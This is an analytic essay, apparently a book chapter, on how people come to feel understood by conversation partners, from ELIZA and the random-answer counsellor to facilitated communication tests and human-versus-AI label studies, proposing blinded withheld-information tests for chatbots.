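The experiment was small, had no comparison group of students who talked to a real counsellor, and didn't measure how well understood the students felt. We therefore can't tell from the paper how much a counsellor who had listened would have added. But the experiment does show that a person can sincerely believe that a partner understands them when the partner's answers have no connection with what the person said. The students were intensely chagrined when they learned of the deception, and all of them were surprised at how much of the advice they had contributed themselves.

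### ELIZA and the user's half of the conversation

The random counsellor took no notice of the students' words. ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT between 1964 and 1966, made use of them. Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Down*, describe how it worked. A script listed keywords in order of priority, with rules for taking a sentence apart and building a reply from the pieces. A simplified, invented rule shows the method on the sentence "I think my sister never listens to me":

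- Find the keyword "my" and keep what follows it: "sister never listens to me".
- Replace "me" with "you": "sister never listens to you".
- Add "Why do you say your" at the front and a question mark at the end: "Why do you say your sister never listens to you?"

The same rule turns "I think my slackwater is over" into "Why do you say your slackwater is over?" The program needs no entry for "slackwater", because it only copies the word into its reply. When it finds no keyword, it can reply with a phrase such as "Please go on".

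ELIZA's best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers. Such therapists tend to repeat a client's statements back for further thought, and Weizenbaum noted that they can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Several early users believed that the program had insight into their lives, and Weizenbaum wrote of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Some of his office workers wanted time alone with it, even though they knew it was a program. Eisenmann and colleagues credit the sociologist Michael Lynch with a simpler possible explanation for this, which is that people may have liked the privacy of talking to a machine.

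Garfinkel worked with ELIZA at Harvard in 1967 and 1968, and in 1969 with LYRIC, a similar program at the University of California, Los Angeles. He published none of this work, which Eisenmann and colleagues reconstruct from his archive. He agreed with Weizenbaum that there was no mystery in the program, but he was interested in how users made sense of its replies. ELIZA supplies half of each exchange, and the user supplies the other half by working out how the reply could be relevant. Garfinkel compared this to a piece for two violins, where a listener cannot tell what one player is doing until the other joins in. Users only have to treat the program as competent until its replies suggest otherwise, as they would a person, and they can do this without a mistaken theory of computers. This explains the office workers better than delusion does, since they had no false belief about what they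 were talking to.

If Garfinkel was right, the conversation should break down when the user stops contributing. In one LYRIC run he typed little except "Uh", "Well" and long rows of dots. The program answered "Well" with "I understand perfectly", prompted him for more, and some turns later printed "MACHINE DOWN". Garfinkel's student William Korn also wrote scripts that randomised the replies, which would have made a good follow-up to the yes–no experiment. But the fifteen runs in the archive seem to be trials by Garfinkel and Korn, and the trials probably ended when a grant application failed, so we don't know how ordinary users would have reacted to the random scripts.

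Eisenmann and colleagues write that people in the yes–no experiments were often more satisfied with random answers. The 1959 paper, at least, cannot support that comparison, because all its participants received random answers. They also argue that the meanings people find in talking with ELIZA are real, since people always produce meaning turn by turn in interaction. This may well be true of the conversation as an event. A student could reach a genuine insight about his father while talking to a counsellor whose answers were random. But shared content requires both partners to apply the terms, and in these conversations only the person did. If a user had asked ELIZA whether the surgeon's silence was a case of slackwater, it could only have rearranged the question or told the user to go on.

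### Chats with messages from strangers

The counsellor and ELIZA both played roles in which odd replies can be excused. In an ordinary chat between equals, an irrelevant message ought to stand out. Galantucci and Roberts (2014), in *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, asked 20 students and professors what would happen if someone in a conversation suddenly carried on as if in a different conversation with a different partner. All 20 thought the first partner would notice.

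They then tried it with 40 students, in two studies of 20. The two students in each pair sat in separate rooms and texted each other for 15 minutes about a cartoon of five famous people. In the first study they looked for differences in colour between their two copies, and in the second they discussed which of the five they would most and least like to spend a day with. Meanwhile another pair was discussing a different cartoon. Four times, the software connected each student to a member of the other pair for 30 seconds without telling anyone.

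*Surprising blindness to conversational incoherence in both instant messaging and face-to-face speech* (Roberts, Langstein and Galantucci, 2016) includes part of one of these conversations. A student looking at one cartoon writes that a blonde woman "looks like a singer", and the message goes to a student in the other pair. That student asks their own partner who looks like a singer. The partner did not write the message, but looks at the cartoon and suggests Cleopatra, who seems to be holding a makeshift microphone. Like Garfinkel's students, the partner made sense of a remark that had nothing to do with them.

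After the chat, Galantucci and Roberts told the students in a questionnaire that some conversations had been crossed, and offered them three dollars for guessing correctly whether theirs was one. Between 27% and 42% of the students said that theirs was not, depending on the study and on which students the researchers excluded. They excluded students whose guess contradicted all their other answers and, in a stricter analysis, also those whose transcript contained no clear sign of a crossing.

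These figures probably understate how many students noticed nothing, because some guessed "crossed" without noticing anything. Galantucci and Roberts also ran 20 people through the same chats with no crossings, and six of them (30%) said their chats had been crossed. Among all 40 students whose chats were crossed, 26 (65%) said so. If the students who noticed nothing also guessed "crossed" 30% of the time, then about half of the 40 noticed the crossing, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. This estimate is rough because only 20 people had uncrossed chats.

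Galantucci and Roberts emphasise that the detection rates were not significantly better than chance, which they take to be 50%. The 30% from the uncrossed chats is a better baseline, and compared with that, the students did notice something. So the studies suggest that many people miss blatant incoherence and many catch it, which is a more moderate conclusion than Galantucci and Roberts draw.

Four outside judges, who knew about the crossings and could take as long as they liked, did much better, correctly classifying 35 of the 40 crossed transcripts. In a note on one of his LYRIC runs, Garfinkel had already distinguished between a finished transcript and the same conversation as somebody goes through it for the first time. A person in the middle of a conversation has to think of something to say next, and may give an odd message no more than a moment's attention. This is a good reason to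 have other people read a chatbot user's transcripts as well as asking the user.

### Planted messages and a nonsense sentence

Crossing conversations is a rather uneven method, because a stray message sometimes fits. Roberts, Langstein and Galantucci (2016), in *(In)sensitivity to incoherence in human communication*, therefore planted messages that could not fit. They had 80 students chat in pairs about photographs of six famous people, and replaced one message from each student with a fake. In half the sessions, the fake named someone who wasn't in the pictures, as in "of these six Oprahs kind of an icon for women like me". In the other half, the fake clashed with the sender's sex, so that a man would seem to call Marilyn Monroe an icon for "women like me". The partners had met before the chat and knew whom they were talking to.

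Afterwards, 27 of the 80 students (34%) said that their conversation had been normal. Roberts and colleagues then told everyone that it had contained a fake message and asked them to find it in the transcript. This check excludes lucky guesses, such as that of a student who suspected a fake because his partner had mentioned watching *Inglourious Basterds*. Of the 80 students, 42 (again about half) had said that there was a fake and could also locate it to within three lines. Of the 27 who had called the conversation normal, 12 could find the fake once they knew that there was one, perhaps because they had noticed it at the time and let it pass.

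In a face-to-face test, an accomplice of the experimenters talked with each of 30 students about questions such as whether they would rather live in a tree or a cave. At least eight minutes in, while the student was silent, the accomplice clearly said, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a sentence the linguist Noam Chomsky made famous as an example of grammatical nonsense. An experimenter ended the conversation a minute later. Only 10 of the 30 students reported hearing a nonsensical sentence, and only one of those 10 could pick it out of a list with 20 others. The remaining 20 students said there had been none and rated their confidence in that answer at 8.8 out of 10 on average.

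Roberts and colleagues believe that nine of the ten noticed the sentence and forgot it within minutes, which is possible because people remember nonsense badly. But the experiment had no group that heard only sensible talk, and in the text chats 30% of people with nothing to notice still reported noticing something. The ten may have been mostly guessing, in which case hardly anyone noticed the sentence.

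Roberts and colleagues suggest that people often talk to enjoy each other's company, and that questioning an odd remark would spoil the enjoyment. People also expect a remark to be relevant and look for an interpretation that makes it relevant, which is close to Garfinkel's explanation. Both reasons seem likely to apply to a friendly conversation with a chatbot.

Unlike the random counsellor, the partner in the chat studies was a real person who understood most of what was said. The crossings took up only two of the fifteen minutes, so these studies don't measure how understood people feel when nothing is shared. They show that failing to notice a misunderstanding is poor evidence that there wasn't one. If the woman with her private word said that no reply had struck her as wrong in several evenings, these results suggest that some could still have been badly wrong without her noticing.

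### A personality sketch that fits everyone

Replies can also seem personal because they would suit almost anyone. The psychologist Bertram Forer demonstrated this in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). He gave his 39 students a personality test, and a week later gave them all the same personality sketch, which he presented as based on each student's own answers. He had taken most of its statements from an astrology book. The statements included claims that the reader wanted to be liked and tended to be self-critical. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students rated the sketch about 4.3 on average for how well it described them.

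The students had some reason to call the sketch accurate, since most people do want others to like them. But they wrongly took its accuracy as evidence that their test answers had revealed something specific to them. Forer didn't compare the sketch with one based on a student's actual answers, so his result leaves open whether a real assessment would have scored higher.

A chatbot's consolation often has the same quality. "Part of you knew before you could say it" will ring true to many people at the end of a marriage. To test whether her chatbot's replies were about her, the woman could rate them alongside replies the model wrote to other people in her position, after someone removed the names and private words and shuffled them all together. If she found the others just as apt, her chatbot's replies would be accurate in the way Forer's sketch was.

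### What a content-free control can measure

This suggests using a content-free control in studies of chatbots. The control's replies cannot depend on what the person means, but the setting, the tone and the person's expectations stay as close as possible to those of a real conversation. People then rate how well their partner understood them. Suppose they give the control 4.5 out of 7 and a working chatbot 5.5 (these numbers are invented). A rating of 4.5 could then arise without any shared understanding. Only the extra point would depend on the chatbot responding to what people said, and even that point might come from skilful paraphrase.

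None of the experiments above measured this baseline for a chatbot. Forer's students rated the accuracy of a written sketch, and participants in the other experiments mostly reported what they had heard or noticed. But the results show that the baseline may be well above zero, so we learn very little from high ratings in a study without such a control.

The control also has to be believable. Someone used to ChatGPT would soon lose patience with random yeses and noes, and a low rating would then reflect the clumsy replies. It might be better to send warm, general replies in the chatbot's usual style, in an order fixed beforehand, or replies the model wrote to a different person with a similar problem. The second method is related to the pseudo-pairs used in studies of naming games.

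However, showing that people find meaning in noise does not show that a language model's replies are noise. When the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, critics attributed his claim to the "ELIZA effect", the impression of intelligence that Weizenbaum's program gave. In the transcript Lemoine published, LaMDA described ELIZA as a collection of keywords and claimed to use language "with understanding and intelligence". This claim is not evidence that LaMDA understood anything, but the description of ELIZA is correct. Because LaMDA works differently from ELIZA, it needs to be tested separately.

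The conversation about the girlfriend suggests one such test. The student first asked whether he should "continue or stop" dating her, then rephrased the question positively, asking whether he should continue. The answer was no. Had he asked whether he should stop, the answer would still have been no, which would have been the opposite advice. A tester can ask fresh copies of a chatbot both versions of a question. A model that gives the same advice each time is responding to something in the situation, which the random counsellor could not do. But it may be giving advice that it would give to anyone with an uneasy father. To show that it has taken in something about this student, it would have to get right a detail it could not have guessed, which is the idea behind withheld-information tests.

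## Facilitated communication and the test with withheld information

In the 1990s, psychologists used withheld information to test facilitated communication, a method for people with autism or severe intellectual disabilities who speak little or not at all. A facilitator supports the person's hand or arm while the person points to letters on a keyboard. Children who had never spoken a full sentence seemed to type fluent ones this way, and many parents and teachers concluded that the children's minds had been normal all along.

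Critics suspected that the facilitators were doing the writing. Someone who steadies a hand can also steer it without noticing, much as people at a séance may push the pointer and believe that a spirit is moving it. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014), in *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, cite reports that facilitators seem genuinely unaware of their part and are surprised by evidence of it. Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*, list false allegations of sexual abuse among the known harms of the method.

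### How the test works

The tester shows the disabled person a picture of, say, a cup, while the facilitator sees a picture of a boat or sees nothing. The tester then asks the pair to type what the disabled person saw. If they type "cup", the word almost certainly came from the disabled person, because the facilitator had no way of knowing it. If they type "boat", the word came from the facilitator.

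A nonsense answer is harder to interpret, since the disabled person may be unable to spell or may not want to take part. The tester adds open trials, in which the facilitator sees the same picture as the disabled person. If the pair does well on those and fails only when the facilitator hasn't seen the picture, general trouble with spelling or with the task can't explain the failures.

Saloviita and colleagues describe an early version of the test from 1993, in which Wheeler and others used a T-shaped screen to show each partner a separate picture. The pairs typed the right word only when the two pictures were the same.

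### Eleven children in Finland

Saloviita and colleagues tested all the children who used facilitated communication in two schools in a Finnish city, so that nobody could say they had picked weak cases. The eleven children were between 7 and 15 years old and had used the method for one to three years. Based on what the children typed, school staff believed that six of them had normal or superior intelligence. In a pilot interview, the researchers asked a ten-year-old boy why he did not type with everybody. The typed answer included the sentence "I want to be sure that I will be understood right."

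The main results were as follows.

| Task | What the facilitator could see | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Naming unfamiliar objects | The object | 33 of 36 |
| Naming familiar objects | The object | 30 of 36 |
| Naming familiar objects | Nothing | 1 of 41 |
| Naming pictures | Different pictures | 0 of 34 |
| Describing pictures | One loosely related word | 0 of 35 |
| Reading words and typing them | The same words | 18 of 28 |
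| Reading words and typing them | Different words | 2 of 72 |
| Typing one's own name | Nothing, including the keyboard | 0 of 8 |

The pairs got 81 of 100 items right when the facilitator had seen the answer, and 3 of 190 when the facilitator could see neither the item nor the keyboard. One of the three was a pocketknife, which had appeared in an earlier round, and the pair had just typed "pocketknife" for a ball. The other two were common words in answers that were only partly right.

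In the picture-naming task, 13 of the 24 answers that made sense wrongly included something that appeared only in the facilitators' pictures. The children saw a car, a train, a cup and a glass, but one pair typed "eat cake she is a woman". One of the facilitators' pictures showed a woman eating a sandwich.

The facilitator's word appeared in 35 of 72 answers (49%) when the two partners read different words, and in 18 of 28 (64%) when they read the same word. If the children had contributed nothing, we would expect these rates to be about equal. The difference might reflect a small contribution from the children, but with so few trials it could easily be due to chance.

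Two of the children could write a little without help. One girl looked at a picture of a teddy bear eating honey and typed the Finnish for "teddyeats honey" on her own. With a facilitator, she typed "ollo illoillo oppi". She evidently knew the answer and could spell it in front of the same tester, so ignorance and nerves are poor explanations for the nonsense. When the tester turned the paper keyboard face down, two children turned it back over, but the others kept tapping the blank side with their facilitators, whose eyes were closed.

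The study had some weaknesses. The tester did not use a screen, but held the sheets of paper out of the facilitators' sight or, where that was not enough, asked them to close their eyes, so a facilitator could have peeked. But peeking would have raised the scores on hidden items, which were close to zero. The researchers also knew which answers came from hidden items when they scored them, but an outsider who did not know this rescored about a quarter of the answers and agreed with them 99% of the time. A study of eleven children cannot rule out that some facilitated typists write their own messages, but these eleven gave no good evidence of doing so. After hearing the results, the special school stopped using the method, while the other school continued.

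### The reviews of 2014 and 2018

A committee of the International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication reviewed the research for *Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014). It found 7 earlier systematic reviews, 1 summary of such reviews, 4 experiments, 11 studies that measured features of the typed messages, 7 qualitative studies and 24 personal accounts. The committee used only the experimental evidence to judge who wrote the messages, because only the experimenters had controlled what the facilitator knew. It reported "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control".

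Hemsley and colleagues updated this review for the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association. They screened 134 papers and kept 18, none of which was an experiment. Three were qualitative studies and fifteen were commentaries, fourteen of which criticised the method. They concluded that there was still no evidence that the messages came from the disabled people. This is correct, but the commentaries add no new test results. The conclusion rests on the earlier experiments, which are strong enough to support it.

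In *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication*, Heyworth, Chan and Lawson (2022) defend the method by setting more than 100 favourable articles against about 40 unfavourable quantitative studies, and they accuse reviewers of ignoring unwelcome evidence. Many of the favourable articles analyse the typed text or describe how people type in everyday settings. An unusual style in the typed text could come from the facilitator, or from the awkwardness of two people typing together. Counting papers doesn't help if most of them could not have detected the facilitator's influence. When Saloviita and colleagues compared the studies published since 1999, they found that every controlled test of message passing had gone against the method and every uncontrolled study had supported it.

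### Letter boards that nobody has adequately tested

In newer methods, such as the rapid prompting method and spelling to communicate, the helper holds up a letter board and does not touch the person. The helper therefore cannot steer the person's hand, but can still move the board or give other cues. Schlosser, Hemsley and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid prompting method and autism spectrum disorder*, found no studies capable of showing that rapid prompting works. Schlosser, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate*, looked specifically for studies of authorship and again found no adequate ones. Their search turned up 5,856 studies that mention these methods, according to *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods*, a news report in The Transmitter.

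No letter-board method had therefore passed an adequate published test by 2026. The claim that these users write their own messages is untested in the sense used earlier, which does not mean it is false. The closest to a published test was a study due to appear in 2018. The Transmitter reports that the journal article was withdrawn after a mother who had served as her son's helper revoked her consent, saying that people could identify her. An abstract that is still online reports blinded and unblinded tests and no evidence of authentic communication. The study covered a single case and was never published in full, so it is weak evidence.

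The Transmitter also mentions a popular podcast that claims letter-board users are telepathic. If the helper is the author, we should expect users to spell out things that only the helper knows, which may look like telepathy.

Jaswal, Wayne and Golino (2020), in *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication*, had nine letter-board users wear eye-tracking glasses while answering questions about an article. The users pointed to about one letter per second, and 94% of their letters were correct for the words they spelled. On average, they looked at 71% of the correct letters before pointing to them, usually about half a second ahead. Jaswal and colleagues argue that a helper could not signal one letter out of 26 that quickly and accurately.

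These results make it hard to believe that the users were just touching whatever letter the helper moved under their finger. But the helper had read the article aloud and knew the questions, so the researchers withheld nothing from the helper. A user who can spell might also need very few cues, because hardly any choice of word is left after "sunfl". The study is better evidence that these nine people can spell than that they decide what to say.

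### Does testing destroy the trust?

Jaswal and colleagues had reasons for avoiding a message-passing test, as a test with withheld information is usually called in this field. Children who don't speak miss the years of practice that other children get in telling adults things the adults don't know, and their letter-board lessons usually cover material that the helper knows. An unfamiliar setting and the anxiety common in autism could make the test harder still. Heyworth and colleagues add that the relationship between typist and facilitator is paramount to the method, and call it "reductive" to treat communication as measurable message passing. These points suggest that testing the pair out of suspicion may destroy the trust they need to communicate.

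This complaint can be fair, because frightened people often do badly in tests and a stranger with a screen may well frighten an autistic child. But a fair complaint identifies a problem with the conditions, and the results should improve when a tester fixes it.

Saloviita and colleagues tried to address concerns raised by Douglas Biklen, a leading advocate of the method. The tester was the school's speech therapist, who had worked with all the children. She usually tested them in her therapy room, with classroom assistants whom the school considered its most successful facilitators, and stopped if anyone seemed uncomfortable. Biklen had also suggested that users might struggle to find an exact word, so the researchers accepted approximate answers and included a task that required only a description. The children still scored close to zero on items hidden from the facilitators.

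The open trials are even stronger evidence against the anxiety explanation. With the same tester and the same toy car and ball, the pairs got 83% right when the facilitator could see the object. To explain the results, anxiety would have to come and go depending on what the facilitator saw. In the picture-naming task, the facilitators did not know that their pictures differed from the children's, so they had no special reason to pass on any tension. Anxiety also doesn't explain why the answer described the facilitator's picture, though it might lead a child to type nonsense.

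The argument about lack of practice is better, because it explains why a child might fail only on hidden items. But it doesn't explain the facilitator's words either, and it is hard to reconcile with what supporters say about everyday use. Heyworth and colleagues cite "naturally occurring message passing" as evidence for the method. In the eye-tracking study, one user spelled "I feel like world is waiting on me". If those were the user's own words, the user told the helper something the helper could not have known. Supporters could reply that naming a hidden picture on request is a separate skill. In that case, they could teach it, perhaps through guessing games, and then run the test.

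If supporters judge a test's fairness by whether users pass it, the defence prevents any test from counting against the method. Heyworth and colleagues say that studies which reduce participants' anxiety are more likely to confirm authorship. This may be because the participants are calmer, or because these studies let the facilitator learn the answers. In 1996, Cardinal, Hanson and Wakeham tried to test users in a natural setting without harming their relationship with the facilitator. A post on a critics' website, *Does Cardinal, Hanson, and Wakeham's 1996 Study Prove Authorship in FC?*, objects that the facilitators had open access to the test words.

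Some supporters do not want more of these tests. Jaswal, Prizant and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Why we need to study assisted methods to teach typing to nonspeaking autistic people*, "More message passing studies are not what we have in mind." They are free to study other questions, but that leaves the claim about authorship untested. David Amaral, the journal editor who invited their commentary, told The Transmitter that message passing is "a very reasonable strategy". He wants tests with enough people to find out whether assisted typing works for some of them.

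Supporters also point to people who have learned to type without help. These people clearly write their own messages now, and the method may have helped some of them learn. Their independent typing does not show who wrote their earlier messages, or who writes the messages of people who still need a helper.

A tester can guard against both unfair tests and endless excuses by asking the people who make the claim to choose the conditions beforehand. The tester then runs open trials, in which the facilitator knows the answers, and hidden trials, in which the chosen conditions must keep the facilitator from learning them. If the pair fails both, something may have spoiled the test. If the pair passes the open trials and fails the hidden ones, it is much harder to blame the conditions.

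### A sealed meaning for a chatbot

With a chatbot, nobody doubts that the model wrote its own replies. The question is who supplied the meaning that the user finds in them. The woman with the private word "slackwater" is in much the same position as a facilitator. She already knows what the word means, and she may read that meaning into a reply without noticing that she has done so. A test therefore has to stop her from helping. It could go like this:

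1. A friend writes a set of new situations that the woman has never discussed with the model.
2. The woman decides alone whether each one is slackwater, writes down her reasons, and seals the list.
3. The friend, who has not seen her answers, gives the situations to the model with its conversation history intact. Each one goes to a separate copy of the conversation, and the model has to answer yes or no before it explains.
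4. The friend also asks about a few situations that she did explain to the model. These are the open trials.
5. They unseal the list and compare the answers.

Sealing the list prevents the woman from changing her mind to fit the model's answers, as Garfinkel's students revised their questions to fit the counsellor's. She shouldn't ask the questions herself, because she might give the answer away to a model that tends to agree, for example by asking "This one isn't really slackwater, is it?" If the model fails the open trials, the app may have lost the early messages, and the friend should fix that before drawing any conclusion.

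The most useful situations are those where her own answer differs from the one her definition implies. Suppose two business partners both know that their firm is finished, and neither says so because each hopes to get his money out first. This fits the definition she gave the model. But to her, people in slackwater stay silent out of tenderness, to spare each other. She has never told the model this, and she can search the chat to make sure. A model that has only her definition will probably answer yes. If her evenings of talk helped the model understand the word more fully, it should be more likely to answer no. The friend can find out how much the evenings added by giving the same situations to a copy that has only the definition.

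The friend could also imitate the trials in which the partners saw different pictures. Suppose a man uses "slackwater" with his own chatbot to mean a time when one person knows that something is over and the other does not. A copy of the model with his conversation history should count the case of the surgeon whose patient does not yet know that the operation has failed as slackwater, but the woman's copy should not if it has grasped her meaning. With the man's permission, the woman could then read both copies' explanations, with names and verdicts removed, without knowing which copy wrote which. If she recognises her own meaning as often in the explanations from his copy as in those from hers, she is probably supplying it herself.

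She might object that a stranger's quiz spoils the connection. This is easy to check with a chatbot. Before she sees any of the situations, she writes a warm opening message in her usual manner. The friend then asks the same questions in some copies of the conversation that begin with her message and in others that don't. If the copies with her message match her sealed list more often than chance would explain, her complaint was right and the plain version of the test was unfair to the model. If they do no better than the other copies, the lack of warmth was probably not the problem.

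## Feeling close to a partner labelled human or AI

The woman with the private word always knew she was talking to a chatbot. If someone had told her that a person was typing the same replies, she might have felt better understood, or no different. Researchers study this with blinding, which means hiding a fact that could bias participants or raters, such as who wrote a reply.

### A friendship with answers written in advance

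*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two double-blind randomised studies with 492 university students. Both used a text version of the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers answer the same personal questions in turn and usually feel close within minutes. Each student answered three warm-up questions about their name, home and degree course, then eight questions of either small talk or "deep talk". Small talk included suggesting a new ice cream flavour, and deep talk included describing a most treasured memory. After typing each answer, the student read the partner's answer to the same question.

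The students rated how close they felt to the partner after the warm-up and again at the end. Each time, they chose one of nine pictures of two circles, which stood for themselves and the partner. The pictures were scored from 1 (least overlap) to 9 (most overlap).

The researchers had collected all the partners' answers in advance, so no partner was present during the conversation. Six sets of answers came from students in a laboratory, and Google's PaLM 2 model wrote six more in February 2024, playing invented students. A virtual waiting room and random pauses of 3 to 10 seconds made the conversation seem live. Closeness rose by about a point in every condition, even though the partner had read nothing the participant wrote.

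| Questions | What students were told | Final closeness with human-written answers (rise) | Final closeness with AI-written answers (rise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | Partner is human | 4.33 (+1.13) | 3.82 (+0.99) |
| Deep talk | Partner is human | 3.85 (+1.07) | 4.48 (+1.33) |
| Deep talk | Partner is an AI | about 3.7 (+1.03) | about 3.7 (+1.02) |

(The two approximate figures follow from the published averages.)

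The pictures measure closeness, which is not quite the same as feeling understood. People can feel close to a diary's writer without thinking the writer knows them. But these students thought they were in a conversation, and people easily take a rise in closeness after a conversation as a sign that the other person was listening.

### Did the AI do better than people?

In the first study, all 322 students believed their partner was human. After deep talk, those who had read the AI's answers felt closer than those who had read real students' answers, by 0.63 points, or about 0.36 of a standard deviation. If we picked one student at random from each group, the one who had read the AI's answers would feel closer roughly 60% of the time. After small talk, those who had read the human answers felt closer, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.091).

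The deep-talk result is weaker than it looks. Subtracting each group's rise from its final score gives a starting score of about 3.15 for the AI group and 2.78 for the human group. By then both groups had read the same warm-up answers, all written by the AI, and both believed their partner was human. The early gap of 0.37 must therefore come from chance differences between the people assigned to each group, and it makes up more than half of the final gap. The rises differ by only 0.26, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six.

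Kleinert and colleagues had committed in advance to comparing final scores, so they didn't choose this analysis because it favoured the AI. They argue that the warm-up already shapes first impressions, so subtracting the early score would remove part of the effect. That is a good reason when the groups have been told different things about the partner, but in the first study they had been told the same thing. It is safer to conclude that the AI's answers did about as well as the students'. A separate test in the paper supports this, finding that scores rose by practically equivalent amounts with human and AI answers across both kinds of talk.

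The researchers attribute the AI's lead to self-disclosure, which they measured by counting words about oneself, emotions and social life. The AI's deep-talk answers scored 38 on this count and the students' answers scored 32. Students also felt closer to partners who scored higher, but the correlation was only 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in closeness. With just six partners of each kind, anything else that set the AI's answers apart, such as their polish, would be correlated with closeness too. The count also does not distinguish real disclosure from invented disclosure, such as the trip to Japan last summer that the AI's "Thomas" describes in the small talk printed by Kleinert and colleagues.

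The paper's discussion section adds that participants who disclosed more themselves also felt closer, but the correlation reported in the results was 0.12 and not statistically significant.

### What the label changed

The second study used only deep talk. It combined the deep-talk students from the first study with 170 new ones, who were told their partner was an AI. About half of the new students were actually reading human answers. Students who thought they had an AI partner rated their final closeness at 3.72 on average, compared with 4.17 for those who thought their partner was human (p = 0.028), a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

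The study supports a label effect, but it doesn't prove the claim in the paper's full title that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". In the raw averages, the AI's lead shrinks from 0.63 under the human label to almost nothing under the AI label. But the test of whether the lead depended on the label gave p = 0.155, so chance alone could well explain the shrinkage.

Students also wrote less when they believed their partner was an AI, about 182 words against 198, and those who wrote more tended to feel closer. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that the label lowered people's motivation, which then lowered closeness. Feeling less close may also have left people with less to say. Some of the difference in closeness probably arose earlier, since the published figures imply that the AI-labelled group was already about 0.27 points behind after the warm-up, when these students had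 read nothing more personal than their partner's name, home and degree course. The label may have caused this early gap, because they had been told their partner was an AI before they began.

### The same reply under another name

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) had already varied separately who wrote a message and who the recipient thought had written it. Recipients felt more heard by the AI's messages than by people's, but less heard when they believed a message came from an AI. Unlike the answers in the Fast Friends studies, these messages responded to what the recipient had described, and the AI detected emotions better than the human writers did.

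The two influences roughly cancelled out. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) note in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* that when the labels in that experiment were accurate, people felt equally heard by humans and by AI. The models and people's attitudes to them have changed since then, so the balance may be different today.

In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Rubin and colleagues gave every participant an empathic reply written by an AI. They randomly labelled each reply as written by a human or an AI, so only participants' beliefs about the source differed. According to *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, participants rated the replies labelled human as more empathic. The more they suspected that the author of a supposedly human reply had used AI to edit it, the lower they rated the reply.

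*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024) describes a similar experiment with medical advice. Participants rated advice as less empathic (by 0.27 of a standard deviation) and less reliable when they thought an AI had written it. They rated it no higher when they thought a human had written it with an AI's help. The label did not affect how comprehensible they found the advice, probably because readers can judge clarity from the text, whereas their judgements of empathy and reliability depend partly on who they think wrote it.

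### A study in which the label made no difference

In *10 questions to fall in love with a chatbot*, Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues (2026) found no significant label effect. Their 307 participants, from Germany and Canada, answered ten questions from the procedure behind the Fast Friends studies, supposedly to test a matchmaking algorithm. They then read the answers of their "perfect match", which ChatGPT had written in every case. Some participants were told that the match was human and others that it was an AI, but the two groups reported similar closeness to the match and interest in it. According to the abstract, the perceived quality and human-likeness of the answers shaped people's reactions instead.

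The analysis in the 2025 preprint *10 Questions to Fall in Love with ChatGPT* could easily have hidden an effect of the label on closeness. It adjusted for how much participants liked the answers, which they rated after learning whether their match was human or AI. If the AI label made people like the answers less, and they felt less close as a result, comparing only people who liked the answers equally would miss that effect.

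The study itself provides some evidence for such a chain. Participants rated the same answers as less natural, human-like, conscious and lifelike under the AI label, and in the AI-labelled group, those who found the answers more natural, conscious and lifelike also liked them more. The label affected how human-like the answers seemed, so the abstract's conclusion that human-likeness mattered "instead" of the label is doubtful. The researchers also didn't vary quality or human-likeness, so they can't rule out that some participants rated the answers more generously because they already felt drawn to the match.

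The researchers also excluded 192 of the 543 people they had recruited (35%) for misidentifying their match as human or AI. It is reasonable to want participants who know which label they received, but the exclusions may also have removed people who read the label and did not believe it, and their disbelief was relevant to the question.

Even without these problems, the study might have missed a small effect. If the 307 participants were split evenly between the labels, an unadjusted comparison would miss an effect the size of the one in the Fast Friends studies more than 40% of the time.

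### Why the studies disagree

The studies may disagree less than their abstracts suggest. The Fast Friends studies and the medical study both found that the AI label lowered ratings by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The matchmaking study can't rule out a similar drop, and its unadjusted averages slightly favoured the human label.

There may also be a real difference between the situations. The students in the Fast Friends studies thought someone was waiting for their next answer, while those in the matchmaking study knew they were reading an existing profile. If an AI label works partly by making people feel that nobody will care what they write, it should matter less when they are not writing to anyone. Nobody has tested this directly, but an experimenter could present the same answers to some people as a live chat and to others as a profile.

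The effect also depends on what the researchers ask. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe earlier research in which people benefited emotionally from 25 minutes of opening up, whether they thought they were talking to a human or an AI. Some of that benefit may come from putting troubles into words, which does not depend on who is listening.

### What each kind of blinding isolates

Hiding the author from the participant isolates the effect of the text. The woman's friend could show her unlabelled replies from her chatbot and from a thoughtful person. If she felt better understood by the chatbot's replies, her opinion of chatbots could not be the reason, unless she recognised its style. But we still would not know whether the chatbot had understood her. In the Fast Friends studies, hiding the author allowed a fair comparison between two kinds of writing, neither of which was written in response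 to the participant.

Labelling the same text as written by a human or by an AI isolates the effect of belief about the partner. If closeness ratings differ between the labels, they partly measure that belief. The label does not change how much the writer understood, so understanding cannot explain the difference.

A label effect does not show that the partner failed to understand. If a friend wrote the woman a perceptive letter and someone told her that a chatbot had written it, she might rate it lower, but it would be no less perceptive. A study that finds no label effect does not show that the partner understood either, because ChatGPT can't have understood matchmaking participants whose answers it had never seen. A label effect also doesn't mean that belief explains the whole rating, since students who thought that their partner was an AI still felt about a point closer to it by the end.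 Studies would also have to measure accuracy to determine how much of the rest is related to accurate understanding.

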